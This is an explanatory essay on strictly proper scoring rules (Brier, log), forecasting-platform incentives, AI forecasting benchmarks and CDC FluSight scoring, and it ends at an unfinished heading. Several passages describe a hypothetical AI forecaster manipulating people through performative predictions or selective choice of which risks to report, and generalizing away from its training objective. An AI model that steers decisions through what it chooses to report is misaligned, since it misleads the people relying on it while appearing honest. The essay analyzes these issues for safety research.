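# Strictly proper scoring rules and the choices they leave to an AI forecaster

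## How a strictly proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best answer

A scoring rule is a formula for grading forecasts that are stated as probabilities. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance tomorrow, the formula calculates a score from the 70% and whether it rained. Meteorologists did much of the early work on these formulas, and economists, psychologists and statisticians took them up later. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get its best expected score only by reporting the probability it really gives to the event.

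The property interests AI safety researchers because they worry about AI systems that only answer questions. Such a system can affect the world because people act on its answers, even though it sounds safer than a system that acts directly. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a highly trusted system that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise, which pushes prices up, and sell if it predicts a fall, which pushes prices down. Either prediction would come true, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the system gives. The designers could try to make it pick the prediction that is better for humanity. But Rubi and Johannes point out that the designers would then have to give a machine the right goals, which is the problem they had hoped to avoid by building a system that only answers questions.

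Discretion here means the freedom to choose among several reports that the scoring or checking procedure treats as equally good, or nearly so. In the stock market case, it comes from the prediction's effect on prices. It can also come from the grading alone. If an examiner accepts any figure above 50% as a correct forecast of an event that then happens, a forecaster that thinks the chance is 70% can say 55% or 99% and get the same grade, and it can pick between them for reasons the examiner never sees. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecaster would expect a worse score from either figure than from 70%. The rest of this section concerns an AI forecaster, meaning an AI system whose only output is probabilities for stated events, though most of the theory predates such systems and was developed with human forecasters in mind.

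### Proper and strictly proper

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports probability r. The report is honest if r = p. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the report's expected score is p times the score it gets if the event happens, plus (1 − p) times the score it gets if the event doesn't happen.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the now-standard definitions. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever p is, no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. They trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, instead uses "proper" for the strict property and "weakly proper" for the looser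 one.

A strictly proper rule makes the true probability the only best report, while a rule that is merely proper can let other reports do equally well. For example, a rule that gives the same score whatever happens is proper, because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. The zero-one score is a less trivial example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster with p = 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 from reporting 0.7, but also from reporting 0.51, 0.99 or any other figure above one half.

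### The proof for the Brier score

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that a forecaster could often do better by studying the grading formula than by studying the weather, and would end up "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of saying what he thought. To remove the incentive to do this, Brier proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

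So a report of r costs (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, and the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + r², because the two terms in pr² cancel. Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term is the expected penalty due to the forecaster's uncertainty. It does not contain r, so no choice of report changes it. The second term is a square, so it is zero when r = p and positive for every other r. The honest report is therefore the only one that minimizes the expected penalty.

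With p = 0.7 the unavoidable part is 0.21. Reporting 0.6 or 0.8 adds 0.01, and claiming certainty adds 0.09.

Brier's paper makes a version of this argument using ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, in a run where it rained three times. Brier added up the squares for both categories, so his figures are double those of the formula above. On his scale, the ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Brier observed that the best constant forecast is always the actual frequency of the event, and told forecasters that they would fool only themselves by putting down nothing but zeros and ones. In *Convexity and incentive design*, his lecture notes on the mathematics of incentives, Border says that people generally credit Brier with showing that strictly proper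 rules exist, but that he finds Brier's argument hard to follow. The credit seems fair, because Brier's result about constant forecasts uses the same algebra as the proof, with a frequency in place of the probability, and lacks only the interpretation in terms of belief.

### Why the square matters

It is tempting to think that any sensible measure of distance from the truth would do as well. Leave out the squaring, and let the penalty be the plain gap between the report and the outcome. The expected penalty is now

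p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r,

which is a straight line in r. A straight line that slopes has its lowest point at one end. For p = 0.7 the expression is 0.7 − 0.4r, so the honest report expects a penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 expects 0.30. The best answer for a forecaster that believes 70% is to claim certainty. The same goes for a forecaster that believes 51%, and anyone reading the reports could not tell the two apart. At exactly p = 0.5 the line is level, every report from 0 to 1 has the same expected penalty, and the forecaster's discretion is complete.

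Neyman makes the point with a rule that looks even more natural, in which the forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. (For a yes/no question this is equivalent to the absolute-error penalty, since the score is 1 minus the gap between forecast and outcome.) His forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports those probabilities, but 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain. Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault in the version of this rule for continuous quantities such as temperature, where it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they think most likely.

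### The log score, and how it differs

Good's rule from 1952 repairs the payment scheme in Neyman's example by taking a logarithm. The forecaster receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened: ln r if the event occurs and ln(1 − r) if it does not. These numbers are negative or zero, and higher is better. The expected score is

p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r),

and its slope as r changes is (p − r) / (r(1 − r)). The slope is positive while r is below p and negative once r is above it, so the expected score climbs to a single peak at r = p and then falls.

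For a forecaster with p = 0.7, the three rules compare as follows.

| Report | Expected absolute error (lower is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.220 | −0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.250 | −0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.304 | 0.294 | −1.389 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 | −∞ |

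The Brier and log columns are both best at 0.7, but they differ in how they rank other reports. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have equally bad expected Brier scores, since both are 0.2 away from the forecaster's probability. The expected log score is worse for 0.9, the overconfident report, than for 0.5. It is infinitely bad for a report of 100%, because that report might give zero probability to what actually happens.

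The contrast is sharper for rare events. Suppose the forecaster thinks a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance but reports 1 in 1,000. Under the Brier score, this understatement raises its expected penalty by 0.000081, less than a hundredth of the increase from reporting 0.6 when it believes 0.7. Under the log score, the understatement raises the expected penalty by about 0.014, around two-thirds of the increase from reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7. Neyman therefore recommends the log score when the person asking cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

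With three or more possible outcomes, the log score and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper rules that depend solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability over the other outcomes.

### A rule for every curve

These two rules belong to an infinite family, and a picture shows how to make the others. The picture is easiest to follow if higher scores are better, so we put a minus sign in front of the Brier penalty.

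For a fixed report r, the expected score is a straight line in the forecaster's probability p. Its height is the score for "did not happen" at p = 0 and the score for "happened" at p = 1. Each possible report has its own line, and a forecaster with probability p does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at p. Tracing the highest line from 0 to 1 gives a curve, G(p), which is the best expected score available at each p. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines can only bend upwards, so G is convex. If the rule is strictly proper, the line for report r touches the curve only at p = r. If it touched at some other p, a forecaster with that p could report r and do as well as by being honest.

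The construction also runs backwards, and this is the more useful direction. Draw any curve from 0 to 1 that bends upwards throughout, with no straight stretches. When the forecaster reports r, draw the tangent to the curve at r. Pay the height of the tangent at the right-hand edge if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge if it doesn't. In symbols, with G′ for the slope of the curve, the payments are

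G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens, and G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not.

If a forecaster's probability is p but they report r, their expected score is the height at p of the tangent drawn at r. The curve is strictly convex, so it lies above each tangent except at the point of contact. Reporting p therefore gives the highest expected score, which is the height of the curve at p. Any other report lowers the expected score by the vertical distance between the curve and the tangent at that point, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence.

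The Brier score comes from the curve p² − p. The tangent at r meets the right-hand edge at −(1 − r)² and the left-hand edge at −r², which are the Brier penalties with the sign changed, and the vertical gap at p is (r − p)², as in the proof. The log score comes from p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the negative of Shannon's entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. We can also invent new rules this way. The curve p³ gives a score of 3r² − 2r³ if the event happens and −2r³ if it does not. This rule rewards honesty too, though this is not obvious from the formulas. The expected score is 3pr² − 2r³, so a forecaster with p = 0.7 expects 0.343 from reporting 0.7, 0.324 from reporting 0.6 and 0.1 from reporting 1.

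The picture also shows why the zero-one score leaves the forecaster the discretion described above. The score's curve is a V whose two straight sides meet at one half. A tangent to either side lies along the whole of it, so every report on that side earns the same score.

The underlying theorem is that the strictly proper rules are exactly the ones that come from strictly convex curves (or surfaces, if there are more than two outcomes), apart from a few technical cases with infinite scores. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated it for finite lists of outcomes in 1956 but, as Border notes, gave no proof. Leonard Savage included a version he called "figurative" in his 1971 account of subjective probability. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Hendrickson and Buehler extended McCarthy's result to continuous quantities, also in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed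 the characterization in 2007, in the published version of their 2005 report.

Someone has to choose among infinitely many rules, and the shape of each rule's curve shows which decisions it weights most heavily. Suppose a person will act on a forecast if it is above some cutoff, for instance by carrying an umbrella if rain is more than 30% likely. A wrong forecast hurts this person only if it falls on the wrong side of the cutoff. Gneiting and Raftery describe Mark Schervish's 1989 result that a proper rule for yes/no questions is in effect a weighted mixture of such decisions, one for each possible cutoff. The weight on a cutoff is given by how sharply the curve bends there. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the log curve bends in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at one half and about 101 at one in a hundred. This is why the two rules score forecasts of rare disasters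 so differently. To be strictly proper, a rule needs some weight in every interval, however short, because a forecaster could change its report within an interval of zero weight without changing its score.

### Honest is not the same as accurate

The "true probability" in all of these results is the one the forecaster actually holds, which may be inaccurate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also distinguish honesty from accuracy in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which proposes a question-answering system called Scientist AI. Honesty in their sense requires the system's answers to be non-strategic, meaning that no preference about an answer's effects shapes it. They say an honest system can still be wrong because its data are thin or its starting assumptions are bad.

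Suppose a forecaster honestly gives a 70% probability to each of a long run of events, and 40% of them happen. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whereas reports of 40% would have averaged 0.24. The rule still worked, because 70% was the best report given what the forecaster believed, and it had no way of knowing better. A second forecaster that knows the figure is 40% but reports 70% anyway also gets 0.33. Neyman notes that the same divergence measures both the expected loss from lying and the expected loss from holding a mistaken belief. The score therefore measures how far the reports were from the facts, but it cannot be used to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

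Strictly proper rules encourage accuracy in one respect, by rewarding forecasters for finding things out. A forecaster at 70% expects a Brier penalty of 0.21, but would expect a penalty of zero if it could learn the answer for certain before reporting. Because the curve G bends upwards, information that may move the forecaster's probability always raises the score it can expect, not counting any resources spent getting the information. How much the forecaster will learn depends on its abilities and evidence, which the rule does not provide.

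### What the proof takes for granted

The algebra for the Brier score is short enough that its assumptions are easy to overlook. There are five.

1. Someone other than the forecaster has fixed the question and the list of possible outcomes in advance. The proof compares different reports on one question. It does not compare one question with another, and p(1 − p), the part of the penalty that no report can change, is much smaller for easy questions than for hard ones. A forecaster that can pick its questions can improve its score without being any more honest or better informed.

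2. The record of the outcome is faithful. The rule compares the report with what somebody writes down, so the best report is really the probability of the record. If clerks miss one in ten of the events that happen, and never invent one, a forecaster that gives the event 70% does best to report 63%.

3. The report does not affect the outcome. In the proof p stays still while r varies. A performative forecast, one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts, breaks this assumption, and the stock market prediction is an example. So would an answer that made the forecaster's later questions easier, if the forecaster cared about its total score.

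4. The forecaster maximizes its expected score. Border states this as an assumption about the expert, and *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* attaches a similar condition, that the forecaster maximizes expected utility. The two match only if utility rises in step with the score. Imagine a cautious forecaster that receives 1 minus its Brier penalty in money, and values money by its square root. With p = 0.7 it does best to report about 0.65, because it gives up a little on average to soften the worse result. Converting the score into something else can do similar damage. Meteorologists often publish skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average score by comparing it with that of a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the score underneath is proper. For an AI forecaster there is a further doubt about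 whether it maximizes the expected score at all. Rubi and Johannes point out that training on historical data may be compatible with several different policies, all of which do equally well on the training set and come apart later. A strictly proper rule in training makes honest reports the best ones on those data. It does not guarantee that the finished system will go on aiming at the score in new situations.

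5. The forecaster has no other stake in what it reports. Under the Brier score, suppose that some outside interest gives the forecaster a benefit of k times r, so that higher reports suit it better. It will then minimize (r − p)² − kr, and its best report is p + k/2, or 1 if that comes to more than 1. With k = 0.1, a forecaster that believes 70% says 75%. There is still only one best report, and the forecaster has no discretion in choosing it, but the report is no longer honest. No threshold protects small stakes either: as long as p is below 1, any positive k, however small, moves the best report away from p.

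## Forecasting platforms where forecasters choose their questions

A strictly proper rule compares different reports on one question, but on public forecasting sites, people also choose which questions to answer, and others judge them by their whole record. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, studied three such sites. The company Good Judgment uses Good Judgment Open to find its "Superforecasters", who come from the top 2% of performers. CSET-Foretell covered technology and security for a research center at Georgetown University. Metaculus hosts questions on a wide range of subjects, including elections and the pace of AI progress. Sempere and Lawsen proved that, under some common ways of combining scores across questions, a forecaster who knows the exact probability of an event can do best by not forecasting it.

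### When the best answer is a blank

Suppose a site ranks forecasters by their average Brier score, and one forecaster's average so far is p(1 − p), with p below one half. An honest report on an event with probability q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), as the proof for the Brier score showed, so a new question can be expected to improve the average only if q(1 − q) is less than p(1 − p). This happens only when q is below p or above 1 − p, because q(1 − q) rises until q reaches one half and then falls symmetrically.

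With p = 0.2, the average penalty is 0.16, and the forecaster should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%. Suppose the 0.16 comes from 50 questions, and the next one concerns a fair coin. An answer of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 however the coin lands, which raises the average to about 0.162. Any other answer has a worse expected penalty, so the forecaster does best to leave the question blank.

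Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average score of b², where b is below one half, will worsen that average, whatever the outcome, by reporting any probability between b and 1 − b. Here b is 0.4, so the average is 0.16. A report of 45% scores 0.2025 at best, when the event does not happen.

Average scores can therefore depend more on the choice of questions than on skill. If two forecasters both know every probability exactly, one who answers only questions at 10% or 90% will average 0.09, while one who takes on questions at 40% will average 0.24. Both are honest, but the first looks far better, even though only the second would help someone with an uncertain question.

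### What happened on the platforms

None of the three sites relied only on average Brier scores, and each had a different problem. At the time, Metaculus used a points system in which forecasters generally lost points only if they were both confident and wrong, which rewarded answering as many questions as possible. One of the two researchers, who was among the site's top 50 forecasters, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community median on every question. At least one of the top ten forecasters had a worse record per question than the community forecast.

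Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell ran on the same Cultivate Labs software, whose scoring had a subtler fault. It weighted a forecaster's score by the share of the question's lifetime in which they had an active forecast, but measured that lifetime only up to the day the question was settled. The first few days of forecasts therefore made up the whole record if the event happened early, but only a small part of it otherwise.

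Sempere and Lawsen work through an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise will not happen, on a question that runs for a year. A forecaster reports r for two weeks and zero afterwards. The expected penalty is

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest at r = 0.74. The forecaster believes 10% and does best to say 74%, which cuts the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. This is also a problem of question selection, if we think of each day as a separate question: the outcome decides how much each day's question counts. The cure is to fix the weights in advance, by counting two weeks as 2/52 of the record whether or not the event happens. The best report is then 10% again. Metaculus already did this.

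Sempere and Lawsen found a real question that fits the pattern, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The crowd's probability started out too high, but they doubt that anyone distorted it deliberately. Good Judgment told them it had known about the flaw since a forecasting program run by the US intelligence agencies, and that the program's other participants had voted against fixing it. It also said that the Superforecasters' in-house platform uses a proper rule.

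A Cultivate Labs developer with the username BenRoesch replied to the points about question selection by saying that the company typically scored forecasters relative to the crowd. Forecasters therefore gained by answering questions where they could improve on the crowd's forecast, which was what the company wanted. BenRoesch accepted that there were edge cases, but said that getting people to forecast at all had been a "much, much bigger problem".

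That seems right for a site whose product is the crowd's forecast, since somebody else will usually answer a question that one person skips. It is a weaker answer if the record is used to pick out the best forecasters, and no answer if there is only one forecaster. A proper score for each answer also ignores how many questions a forecaster answers and which ones. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and that taking account of people's choice of questions can improve estimates of their ability.

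### The repairs and what they still reward

One fix is to use totals instead of averages, but this only works if an answer can score better than a blank, which scores zero. With Brier penalties, every answer would add to the total and a blank would add nothing, so someone who never answered would have the best total.

Metaculus' Baseline score rescales the log score so that, on a yes/no question, a forecast of 50%, which represents ignorance, earns 0 and certainty in the right outcome earns 100. In the example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who believes and reports 80% gets 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, for an expected gain of 28. Honest forecasters never expect to lose points by their own probabilities, so a leaderboard that adds up Baseline scores gives them no reason to abstain. It still favors easy questions. An honest forecaster expects about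 92 points from a report of 99% and none from a report of 50%, so one with limited time benefits from starting with the near-certainties. Repeating the community forecast would also earn a high Baseline score, as Metaculus staff agreed when a reader asked whether one could collect endless points that way.

Scoring each forecast relative to the crowd's removes the advantage of choosing easy questions. If the true probability is q and the crowd's forecast is c, the crowd's expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q) + (c − q)², by the same algebra that gives the extra penalty for a dishonest report. The first term reflects the question's difficulty. A forecaster who reports q has the same first term but not the second, so the difficulty cancels out and the forecaster expects to beat the crowd by (c − q)². If the platform adds up these gains and counts a blank as zero, this forecaster expects to gain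 by answering any question on which c differs from q.

If scores relative to the crowd are averaged, forecasters again have a reason to abstain. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event will not happen. A forecast of zero beats the crowd by only 0.0025 (Sempere and Lawsen give half this figure). They observe that good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question, so a good forecaster would lower their own average by correcting the crowd's mistake.

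Whether copying the crowd is rewarded depends on where the zero point is set. BenRoesch said that copying the crowd scores the same as not forecasting, which is true if the zero point is the score of the crowd's combined forecast. Sempere and Lawsen also consider using the average of the individual scores, which rewards copying. If three people say 20%, 50% and 80%, their mean forecast is 50%. Whatever happens, their average penalty is 0.31 and the copier's is 0.25. The difference, 0.06, is the variance of the three forecasts, so a copier who knows nothing about the subject gains most where the others disagree most. Copied forecasts also make the crowd slower to respond to news, because they stay in the average after the copiers have stopped following the question.

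Metaculus' Peer score belongs to this second family. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everybody else's, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. To limit copying, Metaculus hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions. Peer scoring also gives people a reason to withhold what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the site's top ten forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. A dishonest forecaster could also open puppet accounts and have them make terrible forecasts on the questions she had answered, to look better by comparison.

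Metaculus also wanted to recognize people who research a few questions in depth, so it tried ranking forecasters by average Peer score. The winners were lucky ones with fewer than five answers. When it required 30 answers, the winners all had between 30 and 40. It settled on bringing anyone with fewer than 40 answers up to 40 by adding imaginary questions with a score of zero. Up to 40 answers, the divisor stays fixed, so the average behaves like a total and any question with a positive expected score is worth answering. Beyond 40, each answer increases the divisor, so someone who averages +20 can expect to lower their average by answering a question with an expected score of +10. Metaculus acknowledged that this might discourage strategic users from answering some questions, and raised the idea of letting people declare, before their first forecast on a question, whether it should count.

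Another repair is to fill in a forecast for each question a forecaster skips. Sempere and Lawsen suggest using the community median for missing answers and averaging the Brier score over all questions. Skipping a hard question then no longer makes a forecaster's record look better, and a forecaster who leaves a bad median uncorrected receives the same penalty as the median. However, forecasters get credit for the crowd's accuracy on questions they skip, and they earn nothing extra for being the first to make a good forecast. An organizer could instead fill the gaps with 50%. A skipped question would then score 0.25, the highest expected penalty for an honest forecaster, but forecasters could again expect to improve their scores by copying the community median.

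The last option is to make every question compulsory. Only the organizer then chooses the questions. On a site that relies on volunteers, this rule would worsen the shortage of participants.

### Contests for AI forecasters

Participation is less of a problem when the forecasters are programs, because a bot can answer hundreds of questions without getting bored. FutureEval, Metaculus' benchmark for AI forecasting, includes a $50,000 tournament three times a year. Each tournament has 300 to 500 questions, some written for it and some taken from the main site (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests with about 60 questions each, in which software creates and resolves the questions.

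The bots do not choose the list of questions, but they can leave some blank. A blank counts as zero, and bots are ranked by the sum of their Peer scores, so a bot that joins late starts in the middle of the table. (A bot's share of the prize money depends on the square of its sum, which further encourages it to answer everything but also rewards some gambling when there are few questions.) In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and the winner answered 288 of them. Metaculus reported that two other bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions. They may have been excellent or just lucky, and ranking by sum does not distinguish between the two. It does prevent a bot from climbing the table by skipping questions on which it expects a positive score below its average.

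To compare bots with people, Metaculus used only the 99 questions that appeared in both the bots' and the professionals' tournaments. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in the following season the team of ten professionals beat the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. Metaculus also runs the major AI models itself, with one fixed prompt on most of its open questions, so neither the models nor their developers can choose which questions to answer.

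Comparisons are less reliable when forecasters answer different questions. ForecastBench, another public leaderboard, takes some questions from prediction markets, generates others from databases, and adjusts its scores for question difficulty, as Epoch AI explains. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the Superforecasters answered one fixed set in mid-2024 and that AI systems now answer entirely different questions, so the comparison between them is only as reliable as the adjustment. Copying matters here too. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters that would have scored better on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price they were given.

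Fixing the list of questions moves the choice from the forecaster to whoever writes the list. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a list has 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events with a 5% chance each. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on every toss-up has an average penalty of 0.125. One who gives 5% on every rare event but cuts the penalty on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and wins. If enough of the toss-ups were replaced with rare events, the first forecaster would win.

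Real question lists are unevenly spread across topics and sources. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. About half of the questions from the betting site Polymarket were about sports. Many questions on one list can also depend on the same event, such as an election, so one lucky guess about that event improves a forecaster's whole record.

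The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Researchers often test models on past questions and keep only those already settled. Suppose a test in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given the date of the test can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of one published dataset and 10% of another had this kind of flaw. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Writing questions from old news reports also introduces bias, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues argue that these flaws make the published results hard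 to trust, but do not claim to have proved that the results were inflated.

### "What should we worry about?"

Some requests leave the choice of questions entirely to the AI forecaster. Suppose a city council with money for one large repair asks an AI forecaster for the three risks it should worry about in the coming year, with a probability for each. The AI forecaster has honest probabilities for twenty risks. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of them, and every list would be honest. If the list leaves out an 8% chance that the levee fails, the council will probably spend its money on something else. A later check of the forecasts would not reveal the omission, because there would be no levee forecast to check.

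An AI forecaster that cared where the money went could therefore influence the council by choosing which three risks to name, without misstating any probability. With no such preference, it would still influence the council, because it has to choose the three risks on some basis.

Scoring the list does not solve this. Here are four of the twenty risks, with the expected results of an honest report under the Brier score.

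| Risk | AI forecaster's probability | Crowd's probability | Expected penalty | Expected gain over a 50% forecast | Expected gain over the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake closes the airport | 1% | 1% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Levee fails | 8% | 2% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| Transit workers strike | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| Football coach resigns | 40% | 80% | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.160 |

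An AI forecaster that wanted a low average penalty, or a large gain over a 50% forecast, would rank the earthquake question first, even though the council already has that probability right. Scoring against the crowd is more promising, because it rewards telling people something they don't know, but it ranks the football coach question far above the levee question. The log score narrows the gap between those two from a factor of 44 to about 7 but keeps them in the same order. None of these scores accounts for how much damage a broken levee would do, because they depend only on probabilities and outcomes.

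The council could multiply each score by the damage the event would cause. As long as it fixes the multipliers in advance, honest probabilities still earn the best expected score. But somebody has to estimate the damage, and if the AI forecaster does it, it gains another way to influence the list. The council could instead ask for a forecast of which risks a panel will say, a year from now, deserved the most worry. A strictly proper rule can score that forecast, but it rewards predicting the panel's opinion. If the warning leads the council to repair the levee and the levee then holds, the panel may decide that a levee failure was never much of a risk.

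The most direct solution is for the council to write the list itself, ask the AI forecaster for a probability for every entry, and then rank the entries itself by probability and damage. The forecaster then has one best answer to each question and no say in which questions to answer. But the list will omit the levee if nobody on the council has thought of it.

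## US influenza forecasts and the choice of outcome categories

The writer of a forecasting question has to decide how finely to divide the possible answers. A question about whether a levee will fail has two answers, but one about how bad the flu will get could have four or a hundred. An outcome partition is the list of mutually exclusive categories the writer chooses, which together cover everything that could happen. The proofs that the Brier and log scores are strictly proper assume that this list is fixed.

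The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight since the 2013/14 season (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*). For several seasons, its scoring also gave forecasters credit for the probability they put on categories near the correct one, so they could expect better scores if they claimed more certainty than they had.

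### A probability for every tenth of a point

Until 2019/20 the contest was about influenza-like illness, measured as the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms. Each week, teams forecast seven things: the level of illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the height of the peak. For each, they gave a probability for every category of outcome. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the categories for the timing of the start and peak were single weeks in the 2018/19 season. The categories for illness levels were a tenth of a percentage point wide from 0 to 13%, with one more category for everything above that. A forecast of next week's level was therefore a list of 131 probabilities.

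The ordinary log score can look harsh with bins this narrow. A team that puts most of its probability on the bin from 2.4% to 2.5% scores badly if the figure is 2.5%, which belongs to the next bin. The difference would hardly matter to a hospital, and later corrections to the data could easily move the figure back into the first bin.

CDC therefore gave credit for near misses. Under the rule in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a team's score is the logarithm of the total probability it gave to the correct bin and the bins on either side. In CDC's example, a team gives 20% to the season starting in week 44, 30% to week 45 and 10% to week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the team scores ln 0.6 = −0.51, instead of the ordinary log score of ln 0.3 = −1.20. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019) describe the same rule for the 2015–16 season in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza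 in the United States, 2015–2016*. CDC later widened the credit for illness levels to five bins on each side, or half a percentage point, and left it at one week for the timing questions. This scoring method became known as the multibin log score.

### How credit for near misses rewards false certainty

Suppose a forecaster believes that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If it reports these probabilities and the peak comes in week 4, all three count and the score is ln 1 = 0, the best possible. If the peak comes in week 3 or week 5, only two of the three count, and the score is ln 0.7, or about −0.36. The honest report's expected score is 0.6 × ln 0.7, or about −0.21. If the forecaster claims to be certain of week 4, it scores 0 in all three cases.

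The credited ranges overlap, so probability placed on week 4 counts if the peak comes in week 3, 4 or 5, but probability placed on week 3 doesn't count if the peak comes in week 5. The forecaster therefore scores best by putting its probability where it is most likely to count, even if it expects the peak in a different week.

The forecaster also has discretion under this rule. If it is sure that the peak will come in week 3 or week 4, it scores a perfect 0 however it divides 100% between the two weeks. A forecaster that believes the probabilities are 90% and 10% can therefore report 10% and 90% without lowering its score. The discretion is wider for illness levels, because six neighboring bins all lie within five bins of each other. A forecaster that is sure the level will be between 2.0% and 2.6% can spread its probability over that range however it likes.

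Johannes Bracher, a statistician then at the University of Zurich, pointed out in a 2019 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the multibin score was improper, and gave the details in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (Bracher 2019). The note explains the problem by blurring the forecast, replacing each week's probability with the average for that week and its two neighbors. The multibin score of the original forecast is the ordinary log score of this blurred version, plus a constant. Because the ordinary log score is strictly proper, a forecaster gets its best expected score when the blurred version matches its beliefs, so it has to submit a forecast sharper than those beliefs.

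In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster believes the probabilities of the peak falling in weeks 2 to 6 are 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12. The best report is 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on weeks 3 to 5, because blurring it (averaging each week's probability with those of the two adjacent weeks) gives the forecaster's beliefs exactly. Its expected score is −0.375, compared with −0.447 for reporting the beliefs themselves. In another example, the forecaster gives 60% to week 2, 20% to week 3 and the rest to weeks 4 to 6. The best report puts about 91% on week 3, about 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2, so it would lead a health official to expect the peak in a week that the forecaster considers unlikely.

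Bracher also tried this on the national forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016/17. He treated them as the team's honest beliefs, calculated the sharpened version of each, and scored both sets against what had happened. The sharpened forecasts had better average scores on all seven targets. The largest gain was for illness one week ahead, where the average rose from −0.30 to −0.19. That is like raising the typical probability on the credited bins from 74% to 83%, with no new information about the flu. The smallest gain, 0.03, was for the height of the peak. Many of the sharpened forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thought unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

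The test covered one team in one season, so the size of the gains might not carry over to other teams or seasons. But the algebra does not depend on the data, and the test shows that the incentive was large enough to matter in practice.

### The reply and the change of rule

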